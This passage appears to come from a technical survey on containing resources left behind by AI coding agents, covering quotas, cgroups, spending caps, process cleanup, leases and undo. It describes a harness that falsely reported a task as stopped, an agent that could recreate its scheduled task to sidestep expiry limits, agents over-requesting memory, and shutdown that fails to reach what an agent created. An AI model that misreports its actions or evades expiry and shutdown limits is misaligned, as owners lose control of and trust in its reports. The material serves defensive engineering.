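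The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, defines the risk as an application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. Possible results include an unresponsive service, financial losses and theft of the model. In the financial version, which the entry calls "denial of wallet", an attacker makes so many paid requests that the victim cannot afford them. The 2026 text puts more emphasis on how a request that costs an attacker almost nothing can set off very expensive computation. Invicti adds that the new entry no longer treats limits on the number of requests as sufficient, since one request can now cost far more than another, and that it also calls for spending caps and for circuit breakers that cut off an individual agent.

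The category only partly covers accidental leftovers. All six example scenarios in the 2025 entry involve an attacker, while the DN42 agent was trying to do what its user had asked. The definition is also about running models, so it excludes a forgotten shell loop that fills a disk without calling a model, as well as most of what the DN42 agent rented. "Excessive Agency", third on the 2026 list, fits the DN42 incident better because it concerns systems with more power to act than their task requires.

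The rise to sixth place is weak evidence of how often agents leave things running. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of each ranking. The remaining quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. People use those databases to report security flaws in software. An owner who finds a forgotten monitor and a full disk would probably stop the process and delete the log without reporting the problem.

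## Quotas on processes, memory, disk and spending

A quota is an enforced upper limit on a resource, such as memory, disk space, the number of processes or money. It takes effect whether or not anyone has noticed a leftover process, so it can protect a machine even if growth speeds up overnight. But each quota limits only one resource, so a forgotten monitoring process can stay far below its memory limit while its log fills the disk.

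The table lists the main limits an owner can set for an agent on Linux and what the agent would notice when it reaches each one. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces most of these limits.

| Limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pids.max` | processes and threads in a group | new ones fail to start | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
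| `memory.high` | memory a group uses | the group slows down | slow commands, no error |
| `memory.max` | memory a group uses | the kernel kills a process in the group | "Killed" |
| `cpu.max` | processor time per period | the group waits for the next period | slow commands, no error |
| File-size limit | the size of any one file | the kernel ends the program that is writing | "File size limit exceeded" |
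| Project disk quota | space used by a directory and its contents | writes fail | "Disk quota exceeded" or "No space left on device" |
| Storage limit in Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines) | temporary files of a set of containers | Kubernetes shuts the containers down | nothing, if the agent runs inside them |
| Time limit | time since the start | the command or container ends | a timeout message, or nothing |
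| Token budget | tokens or money | the harness or provider refuses model calls | nothing, because the model cannot take another step |

### Control groups

Most Linux sandboxes rely on control groups, or cgroups, sets of processes whose combined resource use the kernel tracks and limits. A new process joins its parent's group and stays there after the parent exits, so an orphan process still counts towards the limits even if the agent has no record of it.

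The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* presents `pids.max` as a defence against programs that keep copying themselves. With the limit set to 100, the job that doubles every hour would stall at the seventh doubling, using about 1 gigabyte. The agent's next command would probably fail too, because the harness has to start a shell to run it. Someone would have to clean up from outside the control group.

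The kernel never kills a process for exceeding `memory.high`, and in extreme conditions usage can keep rising. The documentation recommends this setting where a separate program watches the group and can step in. If the group reaches `memory.max` and the kernel cannot free enough memory, it kills only processes inside the group. If the owner has also turned on `memory.oom.group`, the kernel kills everything in the group together, which may include the harness.

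`cpu.max` limits how fast a group of processes uses the processor, but not how much it uses in total. A setting of 50 milliseconds in every 100 allows half of one processor, so a forgotten loop could still use 12 hours of processor time a day for as long as the machine runs.

All four settings default to "max", meaning no limit, so they protect nothing until somebody sets them.

Scheduled jobs can also escape these quotas. On an ordinary Linux machine, the cron daemon starts each job, so the job runs outside the agent's control group. A memory limit on the agent would not apply to a nightly command it had added to its owner's crontab. If cron runs inside the agent's container, the container's limits cover both the agent and its scheduled jobs.

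### Limits on single processes, disks and time

Linux also has an older set of limits, which a shell sets with the `ulimit` command. Most apply to each process separately, and a child process gets its own copy of the limit instead of a share of its parent's. Ten processes with a 1-gigabyte memory limit can therefore use 10 gigabytes between them. The limit on the number of processes, however, counts everything running under the same user. If an agent uses its owner's account, the owner's browser and editor also count towards it.

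These limits do little to stop the loop that writes to `watch.log`. A file-size limit would keep the log from growing further, but each time the kernel ended the small programs that write a line, the loop would start them again a second later. A limit on processor time would take a long time to work, because the loop spends nearly all its time asleep. If its shell used a millisecond of processor time on each pass, an hour's allowance would last about six weeks.

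Disk quotas can apply to a user, a group of users or a "project", which is a directory and everything in it. A project quota is usually the best fit for an agent because it can limit the agent's working folder without limiting the owner's own documents. If that folder had a quota of 2 gigabytes, the ten monitors that would fill 20 gigabytes in 11.6 days would reach the quota in about 28 hours, and the rest of the disk would stay usable. But the monitors would keep running and their logs would remain, so the agent could not save any work in the folder until someone made room.

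When a set of containers exceeds its storage limit, Kubernetes shuts them down and discards their temporary files. This stops a process that writes endlessly but can destroy unfinished work. Kubernetes checks usage at intervals, so a process that writes quickly can go well over the limit between checks. If it measures usage by scanning directories, it also misses space held by a deleted file that a process still has open.

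A time limit is the only one of these that reliably catches a quiet loop, because it counts the time a process spends asleep. A limit on the agent's turn stops the agent but may leave its background processes running. The owner can end those too by limiting the container's lifetime, which stops everything inside it.

### Budgets for tokens and cloud services

The operating system cannot enforce a token budget by itself, so the harness or the model provider has to count the tokens. When an agent calls a hosted model, the work happens on the provider's computers while the local process waits for a reply. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, warn that an agent's model use can therefore be unbounded while the agent looks idle to the operating system.

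To enforce a strict budget, the harness must refuse a call before it happens, but it can't know the exact cost in advance because the price depends on the length of the reply. It can reserve the most the call could cost, then release whatever is left over. It also has to subtract the reservations of calls still in progress from the available budget. Otherwise, it could approve ten simultaneous calls costing up to $0.50 each against the same last dollar and spend $5.

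Spending continues after an alert until somebody reads it and acts. At the DN42 agent's average rate, leaving an alert unread from midnight until eight in the morning would cost another $2,176. Li and colleagues similarly point out that using software to detect an agent's misuse of resources does not stop the agent.

A prepaid wallet limits spending as long as it can run out. With $20 in it and no automatic top-ups, the scheduled prompt that costs $14.40 a day would fail after about 33 hours. If the wallet refills itself, the job keeps running and triggers another $20 card payment every 33 hours, with no upper limit on the total. Capping refills at five a month would limit spending to $100 a month plus whatever the wallet already held.

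Cloud resources need a different kind of cap, because refusing new requests doesn't end the charges for machines already running. An owner can instead limit how many machines run at once and how much each costs per hour. Three machines at no more than $2 an hour each cannot cost more than $144 a day. A hard spending cut-off that shuts machines down would also limit the total, but it would stop websites and backups along with forgotten machines.

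### What sandboxes limit by default

Running an agent in a container does not necessarily limit what it can use. Docker, a widely used container tool, sets no resource limits by default, according to its *Resource constraints* page. Without limits, a container can start as many processes and use as much disk space, memory and processor time as the host machine allows.

Docker's memory setting can also let a container use more than the amount specified. With `--memory=300m` and no separate setting for swap (disk space used as extra memory), a container can use 600 megabytes in total if the host has swap.

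Coding agents that run directly on an owner's computer have similar gaps. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that none exposed a memory limit or a policy for running out of memory. They also found no documented limit on file sizes or the number of processes. A process left behind by one of these agents can generally use any resources that the owner's own programs can.

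Hosted sandboxes offer more control over processor time and memory, but they often share these resources between customers. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how two commercial services do this. Modal guarantees a sandbox a certain amount of processor time and sets a separate maximum, which the sandbox can use when the host has spare capacity. E2B assigns physical memory to a sandbox only as the sandbox uses it. DeepSeek's internal sandbox system also accepts new sandboxes based on what existing ones are using, so their limits can add up to more than the machine has.

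In all three, a sandbox's limit is the most it may use, and a busy machine may be unable to supply that much. A leftover process that stays within its limit can therefore still slow down somebody else's agent.

### Why one memory limit fits agents badly

The right memory limit for an agent's container is hard to choose because the agent needs little memory while it waits for the model and may need a great deal for the next command. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *AgentCgroup* by running Claude Code on programming tasks from open-source projects. They recorded 144 runs, 111 on different tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 on a subset of those tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, and they sampled its memory use every second.

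The harness used a steady 185 megabytes of memory. Nearly everything above that came from the commands it ran, such as test suites and package installations, which typically raised the total temporarily to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. The largest bursts lasted a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical-imaging library called pydicom, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times the run's average of 264.

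Reserving enough memory for that container's peak would leave over 90% of the reservation unused on average, and a 128-gigabyte machine would have room for only about 32 such containers. A limit near the average would let the agent read and edit files, but would trigger a kill the first time it ran the tests.

Past runs are a poor guide for setting quotas. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. Across the tasks, which all ran in the same kind of container, peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes.

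Memory can also build up during a single run. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. One GLM run had 56 repeats. Earlier attempts sometimes still held memory when the next began, up to 502 megabytes. If that came on top of the harness's 185 megabytes, a 1,000-megabyte limit would leave 313 for the next test run. The same tests might then pass on the first attempt and be killed on the fifth, even if the code had not changed.

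Zheng and colleagues stress that a kill can destroy the agent's conversation, and that a restarted agent may take a different route. This is a serious problem if the harness dies, but the kernel is more likely to kill a test run using several gigabytes than a 185-megabyte harness. Unless `memory.oom.group` is on, the agent will often survive and see only that its command failed.

### Separate limits for each command

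Zheng and colleagues responded by building AgentCgroup, which gives each shell command its own control group inside the agent's larger one. A small wrapper around the shell creates the group when the command starts, records the command's peak memory, and removes the group when the command ends. The owner could then allow 50 megabytes for checking a file's history and 2 gigabytes for running tests, and also limit the agent's total memory. When memory is short, the system slows less important work, then freezes it, and kills processes only as a last resort.

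Giving each command a separate control group might also help with leftover processes. Linux will not remove a control group that still has a process in it, so if a command left a loop running in the background, its group would remain after the command returned. An owner could then see which command started the loop. Zheng and colleagues do not report trying this.

The test of AgentCgroup was small. It replayed the memory use of three recorded runs at 50 times normal speed, treating one as high priority and two as low priority. Together, the runs needed about 1,233 megabytes at their peak but had 1,100 to share. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority runs. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority run took only 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 megabytes, 95% of the high-priority run's memory requests took no more than 50 milliseconds, compared with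 71 without AgentCgroup.

This is good evidence that slowing low-priority work can keep a process from being killed. It provides little evidence about separate limits for each command, because the test set limits and priorities for whole runs. The experiment also used recordings, so agents could not change their behaviour when memory ran short.

### Delaying a command instead of slowing it down

Slowing a command lets the agent keep running but can mislead it. Some agents change a program, time it and keep the change if the program runs faster. If another sandbox takes some of the processors during a timing, the agent may discard a good change or keep a bad one.

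TideSand avoids this by making heavy commands wait until the machine has room. It sits between the agent and the model, and holds back any reply that contains such a command. The delay looks to the agent like a slow model. TideSand estimates how much processor time the command will need from the highest peak among that sandbox's last three heavy commands. It adds this estimate to current use and any recently started work that the measurements don't yet show. The command can start if the total is no more than 70% of the machine's processor capacity and there is enough memory bandwidth.

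If several commands turn out heavier than expected, TideSand can roll some sandboxes back to a checkpoint taken just before the command and run them later. It made checkpoints for fewer than 3% of commands and used fewer than 0.5%. Its checkpoints include the running harness, which weakens Zheng and colleagues' claim that an agent's working context cannot be checkpointed.

In tests on three sets of demanding tasks, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as a system that reserved each sandbox's full allowance. That system left most of the machine idle. During one six-hour run, it used an average of 23% of the processors and never more than a fifth of the memory.

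Li and colleagues also adapted AgentCgroup to run in their own software and compared the two. They measured the share of commands that took less than 10% longer than on an uncrowded machine. Under AgentCgroup, that share was 52% to 84%, which was 9% to 42% below TideSand's. The original AgentCgroup might do somewhat better, but it slows work down by design, so it would probably still distort timings.

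Crowding affected final results as well as individual timings. Li and colleagues took finished solutions to a set of tasks about making algorithms faster and scored the same solutions under different systems. Accepting sandboxes whenever the machine seemed to have room changed the scores by an average of 77%, though this varied enormously between tasks. TideSand changed them by an average of 4%, about what you would expect from running the tests twice.

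Neither TideSand nor AgentCgroup checks whether a process is still needed. A forgotten busy loop would add to the use that TideSand measures, just as a needed process would, and other agents' commands would wait longer.

### Limits around an agent and limits inside it

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues looked inside agents for six ways of controlling or measuring resources that are standard in operating systems: per-process limits, control groups, disk quotas, network rate limits, a record of what each task uses, and a quota on tokens or computing. They classed all six as missing.

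Control groups and disk quotas work on agents, but a container's limits apply to everything inside it as one unit. Suppose a 4-gigabyte container holds an agent, three helper agents and a database left over from last week. The limit protects the rest of the machine, but it doesn't divide the 4 gigabytes between them. If the database takes 3 gigabytes, a helper's test run may fail for lack of memory, and no record connects the failure to last week's task.

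The verdicts come mostly from documentation. Li and colleagues ran experiments on 25 of their 116 mechanisms and found that two that had looked missing existed in a weaker form. Some of the six could change in the same way. Hou and colleagues found that most agent frameworks offer some limit on repeated model calls, which suggests that limits on token use are less rare in agent software generally than in the products Li and colleagues examined.

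AgentCgroup shows that owners can set quotas without waiting for agent developers to add them, because its wrapper requires no changes to the harness and the kernel enforces the limits. This also meets Li and colleagues' main requirement, that protection should sit outside the model. A prompt that asks an agent to use less than 2 gigabytes does not enforce that limit, so the agent can still use 3.

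### Telling an agent about its limits

An agent that knows its limits can plan around them. Suppose it has $5 left and each check of `report.csv` costs $0.05. It can afford 100 checks, which would last a little over eight hours at one every five minutes, or just over four days at one an hour. It could choose the longer interval and tell the user when the checks will end. If it didn't know its budget, it would probably check every five minutes until the harness refused a call, and the user would get no further updates.

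Memory use is harder for an agent to check. The kernel keeps a group's current use and limit in files, which the agent can read if its container exposes them. Docker warns that the more familiar `free` command reports the host's swap when run inside a container, so its output can mislead the agent. Li and colleagues found that none of the three coding agents they tested had a tool for seeing memory use.

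An agent that hits a limit also gets little information about what went wrong. The message "Killed" does not mention memory, and a command that slows down comes with no explanation. An agent that already tends to rerun failing tests may well try the same command again. AgentCgroup would instead add a plain explanation to the command's error output, with the peak memory and a suggestion to try something smaller, such as running part of the test suite.

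AgentCgroup also lets an agent label a command as needing high or low memory before running it, and the system sets the limit to match. The label gives the operating system information it otherwise lacks about the coming command. This is useful because memory use depends much more on the command than on the length of the task. Zheng and colleagues found almost no relation between peak memory and the number of exchanges with the model, but test runs needed far more memory than routine file operations.

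The weakness is that an agent has no reason to ask for less than it might need. If it labels every command "high", every command gets the same generous limit. An agent that asks for too little gets an explanation after its command is killed, but nothing corrects an agent that keeps asking for too much. An owner could compare each label with the recorded peak usage and lower the allowance of an agent that regularly overestimates.

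TideSand estimates an agent's resource needs from its recent commands, so it doesn't need the agent's cooperation. But the estimate is likely to be wrong when the agent's work changes, for example when it has run three modest commands and is about to compile a large program. A declaration from the agent could cover that case. The two methods would work well together, with recent use as the default and a declaration when the agent expects something unusual. Neither study tested declarations with a live agent, so their accuracy is unknown.

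### Jobs that fit under every quota

Quotas work best against leftovers that grow, but many leftovers do not. An agent might leave behind a job that runs for a second every hour, uses 10 megabytes of memory and adds 100 bytes to a log each time. This job would never come near a limit on processes, memory or processor time, and its log would take more than 20,000 years to fill 20 gigabytes. Limits tight enough to stop it would first stop almost everything else on the machine.

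Small costs can get past a quota in the same way. If the hourly job makes a $0.05 model call, it costs $1.20 a day, well within a daily budget of $5. Because that budget resets each day, the job can run forever, at $438 a year. A total budget of $20 for the job, with no refills, would stop it after 400 runs, or just under 17 days. But someone would have to set that separate budget when creating the job, and few people would think to do so for a five-cent call.

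Quotas on the agent's machine also do not cover what the agent does elsewhere. Renting a 48-processor machine from a cloud service takes a few kilobytes of network traffic and almost no local memory, and the rented machine does not count towards `pids.max` or `cpu.max`. Sending a message to a thousand people or deleting a record from a shared database also uses few local resources, so a control group cannot distinguish either from a harmless request, such as checking the weather.

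## Stopping processes and making scheduled jobs expire

A leftover job that stays under every quota keeps running until someone stops it or it expires. To stop it, an owner has to find everything the agent started, and Linux soon loses the connection between an agent and its processes. Giving each job an end date when it starts avoids this search, because the job stops on that date unless someone asks to extend it.

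### Why ending an agent can leave its processes running

Linux records the PID of each process's parent, so a program can stop an agent by following these links down from the harness to find its processes. Suppose the harness starts a shell as process 500, and the shell starts the `watch.log` loop as process 501. When the shell exits, process 1 usually becomes the loop's parent. The loop then looks like any service started at boot, and the program can't reach it by following links from the harness.

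Killing the harness first doesn't stop the processes it started, because a signal to one process does not reach its children. The kernel can signal a whole process group (a set of related processes) at once, and closing a terminal normally sends a hang-up signal to the programs attached to it. But the standard command `setsid` starts a program outside its old group, and `nohup` makes a program ignore hang-ups. An agent has good reason to use either for a web server that should keep running after the command that started it ends.

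The harness could record the PID of everything it starts, but Linux reuses PIDs, so killing process 501 a week later might end an unrelated program. According to Nous Research, Hermes stores a process's start time along with its PID and checks both before deciding that the process behind an unfinished run is gone.

### What happened when three coding agents stopped a task

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues tested whether coding agents could stop their own background tasks. A script issued the tool calls in place of a model, so the results depend only on the harness. After each run, the researchers checked the container's process table instead of relying on the tool's reply. Each agent behaved the same way in all five of its runs.

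Claude Code 2.1.289 reported that it had stopped the task and deleted it from its task list, but the process kept running with process 1 as its parent. Codex CLI 0.160.0 sent Ctrl-C to the task's terminal and stopped exactly the right process. Gemini CLI 0.62.0 could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and the IDs it listed referred to a wrapper shell instead of the program running inside it.

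For leftover processes, a false report of success is probably worse than a missing stop tool. Without the tool, an agent can still look for the process and kill it through the shell, but an agent that has just read "success" has little reason to look, and its task list no longer shows anything to stop. Li and colleagues recommend task IDs that cover a process and all its descendants, and a stop command that checks its own result. They have notified the vendors, so later versions may behave differently.

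Scheduled jobs can also come back when a user resumes a session. Li and colleagues found that a scheduled task in Claude Code was still there after they resumed the session, although it did not run within 200 seconds in their tests, which had no interactive interface. Anthropic documents this as intended behaviour. Resuming a session restores most unexpired scheduled tasks but does not restart background commands. Tasks run only while Claude Code is open and idle, which may explain why the researchers' task never ran. Closing a session therefore only pauses a recurring prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask the user again before restoring a schedule.

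### Stopping a whole process tree

The most reliable method on Linux is to kill the agent's control group, because a loop stays in the group even after its parent exits. Writing "1" to the group's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in the group and any groups below it, including processes that are starting children at that moment. The processes get no chance to save their work. This also kills the harness if it is in the same group, which is another reason to give each command its own group, as Zheng and colleagues did.

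Containers usually run in a process namespace, which numbers the processes inside it separately. The first process in the container is number 1 and becomes the parent of any orphaned processes. When it exits, the kernel kills everything else in the namespace. Stopping a container therefore ends any detached loop inside it, even one that nobody has found. But if an assistant's container runs for months, the loop can also run for months.

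Most Linux distributions use systemd, a service manager that runs as process 1. Its scopes are named control groups for processes that another program has started. An agent could start a file watcher like this:

`systemd-run --user --scope --unit=watch-report -p RuntimeMaxSec=1h ./watch.sh`

The owner can then stop `watch-report.scope` by name. By default, systemd sends every process in the scope a signal to exit and kills any that remain after a delay. The `RuntimeMaxSec` setting ends the scope after an hour, even if the agent is no longer running.

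When the Hermes gateway runs as a systemd service, it starts each scheduled job in a scope so that restarting the gateway does not kill the job. If Hermes cannot create a scope, the job still runs by default, but restarting the gateway kills it.

Without control groups, a clean-up program has to follow parent links, so it must signal the children before their parent dies. Even then, a process can start another child just after the program has listed the tree. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, Hermes deals with this by briefly pausing the process tree when a script runs too long, scanning it again, and then killing the descendants and the parent. This also catches children that have moved to their own terminal session. Nous Research calls the method best effort, because a scan can fail or lack permission. Cancelling a scripted job also ends its background processes, and removing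 a job cancels any run in progress.

On Linux, OpenClaw runs a separate process that holds on to a watcher's descendants, even if they detach. This process must finish stopping them before the watcher can restart. If OpenClaw loses track of the process, it puts the watcher in an error state and leaves a person to check what is still running. According to OpenClaw's documentation, disabling a watcher guarantees only that it won't restart automatically, not that it has stopped.

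All these methods cover only processes on the machine, and usually only those that descend from the agent. Killing the processes in an agent's control group leaves the agent's crontab entries in place, so the scheduled commands will run again.

### MemMux and groups of coding agents

*MemMux* (Muku, 2026) tested clean-up on coding agents running side by side. MemMux launches the agents and measures how much memory each one's process tree uses once a second. It needs no administrator rights and does not use control groups, so it also runs on macOS.

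To stop an agent, MemMux signals all its descendants while the agent's first process is still alive. If that process has already exited, MemMux uses the PIDs it recorded earlier. It also uses these records to detect and report escaped processes, which once belonged to an agent but are now outside every agent's tree.

Muku compared MemMux with tmux, a popular program for running several terminals at once, and with a raw baseline that started agents directly and killed only the first process of each. Most tests replaced the agents with a simple program that used memory and started a child process. Ten seconds after ten of these programs were shut down, the raw baseline had left ten orphaned processes holding 303 MiB (about 318 MB) of memory, while tmux and MemMux had left none.

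The result was similar when Muku shut down three real Claude Code agents in the middle of their work. The raw baseline left three processes holding 525 MiB, while MemMux and tmux left none. These tests show that killing only an agent's first process can leave others running, but they give no reason to prefer MemMux to tmux for clean-up.

MemMux did better at detecting escaped processes. In this test, each stand-in program started a process that created a child and then exited, leaving the child running under process 1. MemMux reported all ten escaped children, while tmux and the raw baseline could not detect them. The children stayed alive for several seconds, long enough for a scan that runs once a second to find them.

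If a process detaches before MemMux detects it, MemMux never records it and so misses it however long it runs. Agents could easily cause this, because a command such as `nohup ./watch.sh &` can start a loop and return in a fraction of a second. Muku suggests watching for new processes directly instead of relying on periodic scans.

MemMux also limits memory use by reserving an agent's estimated peak memory before the agent starts, and making it wait if the reservation would exceed the budget. Muku tested this with twelve stand-ins for agents, each needing about 1.5 GiB, on a machine with 15.3 GiB of memory and a budget of 7,500 MiB.

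| | Peak memory (MiB) | Peak swap (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw baseline | 15,075 | 1,882 |
| tmux | 15,347 | 2,165 |
| MemMux | 7,479 | 0 |

MemMux stayed within the budget by running at most about five of the twelve at once. Muku did not measure how much this slowed the work. The recorded peak was only 21 MiB below the budget, and a scan once a second could have missed a brief rise above it.

If memory runs short anyway, MemMux first kills escaped processes, then suspends or restarts agents. As a last resort it kills an agent, after saving a record of the agent's uncommitted code changes. Muku tested this last step once, on a single task. The changes survived, but someone still has to restart the work by hand.

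Monitoring took 0.6% of processor time with one agent, 1.5% with five and 2.7% with ten, which exceeds Muku's 2% target. The escape and memory tests used only stand-ins, and no test involved more than twelve agents. Muku did not compare MemMux with control groups, but acknowledges that control groups enforce limits more strictly where available. An owner with administrator rights on Linux would do better to kill the control group, because that also stops the fast `nohup` command that MemMux can miss.

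### Leases and deadlines

When a system relies on process clean-up, a leftover job keeps running until someone stops it. A lease instead lets the job run for a fixed time, after which it stops unless someone has renewed the lease.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, introduced the lease for computers that share files over a network. A lease let a computer keep a local copy of a file for a fixed term, during which the server could not change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashed, the server could wait for the term to end before changing the file. Shorter terms reduced that wait but required more frequent renewals. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases performed well.

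A lease on a background job works the same way if something outside the job enforces it. The job then ends on time even if the agent has forgotten it and the owner never knew about it.

Kubernetes offers two time limits for a Job, a piece of work that is supposed to finish. `activeDeadlineSeconds` limits how long the Job may run, after which Kubernetes ends its containers and marks it as failed. `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` deletes a Job some time after it finishes, so it would never remove an endless loop. Neither setting applies unless someone chooses a value.

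A deadline on a Job also does not end the schedule that creates it. A Kubernetes CronJob creates a new Job at set times and has no field for an end date. If it starts an endless loop every hour and each Job has a ten-minute deadline, the loops will run for a total of four hours a day until someone deletes the CronJob.

### Expiry rules in agent schedulers

A recurring task in a Claude Code session expires seven days after it is created. It runs one last time and deletes itself, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Under the stricter rule in place in March, tasks expired after three days and disappeared when the session closed, according to *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026). The scheduled prompt that costs $14.40 a day could have cost $43.20 under the old limit and can cost $100.80 under the current one.

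A session can also hold no more than 50 scheduled tasks. Expiry alone would not control the job that schedules a copy of itself every hour, because each copy would get its own seven days. The cap would stop the copying at the sixth doubling.

Claude Code can also choose the interval for a repeating prompt itself, in which case each run has to schedule the next one. If a run neither schedules another nor ends the loop, Claude Code tries once more about 20 minutes later and then stops. A forgotten loop therefore ends on its own, unlike a forgotten shell loop, which keeps running.

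The seven-day limit does not cover all of Claude Code's scheduling. For longer work, Anthropic recommends desktop tasks or cloud tasks. Cloud tasks don't need the user's computer, and they are the easiest to forget because the user has no open session as a reminder.

In Hermes, a recurring job runs until someone removes it, unless its creator sets a number of repeats. An hourly check set to repeat twelve times would end after half a day. Hermes also prevents scheduled runs from creating more scheduled jobs unless the owner allows it, so by default a job cannot copy itself. It stops an agent's run after ten minutes without activity, but a run that keeps calling tools can continue for hours.

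OpenClaw's watchers have no end date either. A watcher enters an error state after five consecutive runs of less than a minute, which catches one that keeps crashing but not one that works well and that nobody needs. Deleting the conversation that created a job does not remove the job, although OpenClaw warns the user about this first.

OpenClaw limits how long each run can last. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, an older guide, the default limit was 60 minutes for a scheduled agent with its own session and ten minutes for a scheduled command. But if the program controlling a watcher in a container crashes, the watcher can keep running until OpenClaw recovers and removes it, because the container has no lease of its own.

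### How long a lease should last

A short lease stops a forgotten job quickly but needs frequent renewal. The best lease length depends on the cost of a renewal (*r*), the rate at which people abandon such jobs (*a*), and the daily cost of running the job (*c*).

With a lease of *T* days, a job that stays useful for 1/*a* days on average needs about 1/(*aT*) renewals, at a total cost of *r*/(*aT*). When its owner loses interest, about half a term remains on average, which wastes *cT*/2. Together these come to

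*r*/(*aT*) + *cT*/2

This total is lowest when both parts are equal, which gives a lease term of √(2*r*/(*ac*)). The formula is approximate and works best when the lease is much shorter than the job's useful life.

If people abandon jobs like the $14.40-a-day prompt after 30 days on average, and each renewal costs $0.50 (one minute of someone's time at $30 an hour), the cheapest lease lasts about 1.4 days. With that lease, renewals and running the job after its owner has lost interest cost about $21 in total over the job's life. A three-day lease would cost about $27 and a seven-day lease about $53, mostly for running the abandoned job. A one-hour lease would cost $360 in renewals alone.

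The table keeps the same renewal cost and abandonment rate and changes only the cost of running the job.

| Job | Running cost per day | Cheapest lease |
|---|---|---|
| A shell loop using a tenth of a cent of electricity a day | $0.001 | 173 days |
| A $0.05 model call every hour | $1.20 | 5 days |
| A $0.05 model call every five minutes | $14.40 | 1.4 days |
| The DN42 agent's cloud resources, at their average rate | $6,528 | 1.6 hours |

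A single expiry term for every job will therefore be too long for some and too short for others. Seven days is the cheapest term for a job that costs about $0.61 a day. A scheduler with a rough estimate of each run's cost could suggest a suitable term when the user creates the job. Jobs whose costs grow, such as the one that rereads its own notes, need a shorter term than their first day's cost would suggest.

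### Agents that renew their own leases

If an agent renews its own leases, renewal takes almost no effort, so the formula would give very short terms. But these renewals show only that the agent is still working, not that anyone wants the job.

A scheduled job running in Hermes holds a five-minute lease, which a background thread renews every minute, according to Nous Research. If the process dies, the lease lapses, so Hermes can detect the crash and recover. An unwanted job that runs normally can keep renewing this kind of lease.

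Requiring an agent to renew its own jobs could still stop the ones it has forgotten. If Ash's two scripts had needed Ash to renew them every day, they would have stopped once a new session lost track of them. This protection disappears if the agent automates the renewal. In Claude Code, a user extends a recurring task by cancelling it and creating it again, and the model has tools for both. A task could therefore run indefinitely without breaking the seven-day rule if its stored prompt included an instruction to recreate it every six days.

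The harness could prevent this by letting the agent renew a job only up to a total lifetime that the owner sets and only the owner can raise. OpenClaw already applies similar limits to timing. An agent can propose a recurring job's next run time, and OpenClaw adjusts it to fit the job's minimum and maximum intervals.

Asking the owner about every renewal would not work well either. Twenty jobs with 1.4-day leases would produce about 14 questions a day, and most people would soon approve them without reading. One weekly question covering all the jobs that use few resources would take less time and might get more attention. Jobs that use more could keep their own shorter leases.

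### Useful jobs that expire unnoticed

Expiry can also stop jobs that people rely on. If a backup job expires, its owner may find out only when a disk fails and the latest copy is three months old. Expiry is especially risky for a monitor that reports only problems, because its owner may take its silence to mean that all is well.

Adding the expected cost of a missed renewal to *r* accounts for this risk in the formula. If owners miss 2% of renewals and each lapse costs $50 in lost coverage and repairs, every renewal costs $1 more, and the best lease for the $14.40-a-day job lengthens from 1.4 to 2.5 days. A backup that costs little to run but a lot if it fails might need renewal only once a year.

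A warning before the deadline would prevent many of these lapses. The message from an expiring task's last run is a natural place to tell the owner that no more runs will follow. The scheduler should also pause the job instead of deleting it, so that an owner who misses the warning can restart it without reconstructing the prompt. It should keep the job's files too, because stopping a backup by mistake does much less harm than deleting the copies.

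Hermes has several warnings for jobs that stop working, including, according to Nous Research, one for jobs more than 15 minutes overdue and another, by default, after three failed runs in a row. But its health check covers active jobs, so it may not help with a job that has used up its repeats and has no more runs scheduled. A separate monitoring service set up to receive a message every day would detect a missing message, whatever the reason.

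Leftover jobs can stop useful ones. If a runaway log fills the disk that holds Hermes's job records, Hermes stops running scheduled jobs, because without a record it might run them twice. It sends a single notice to the owner's usual chat channels. Setting the job that writes the log to expire would protect scheduled backups on the same machine.

### Extending shutdown to what an agent creates

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied how to design an agent that accepts correction from the people responsible for it. One of their requirements is that people can still shut the system down after it has modified itself or created new subsystems. Otherwise, an agent could obey a shutdown command while something it had built continued the same work. They examined several ways to give an agent suitable goals and found none that met all their requirements.

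Their concern was an agent whose goals might give it a reason to avoid shutdown, but a process can be left running without any such goals. The test of Claude Code's stop command used a script in place of the model, and the process still survived. An entirely cooperative model could therefore fail the requirement because of its harness.

The requirement allows processes and services to keep running after an agent stops, as long as the owner can still find them and turn them off. A control group or a container lets the owner do this for processes on one machine, but remote services need their own arrangements. For example, an end date on each machine that the DN42 agent rented would have limited the bill even if the operator had forgotten about the machines.

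## Undoing an agent's changes

Stopping a leftover job prevents further changes but does not reverse those it has already made. An owner can reverse some of them by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of a system's state. A system can also hold changes in a transaction until they pass a check, so that any that fail never take effect. Once a job has affected something outside the machine, the only option is often a compensating action, a later step that offsets the effect, such as a refund or a correction.

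In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building undo into the software that runs language-model agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than code that hasn't run yet, so an agent could act first and its user could check afterwards, provided mistakes can be reversed. For actions that can't be undone, they proposed "damage confinement", which limits the possible harm in advance, for instance by letting an agent read emails but not send them.

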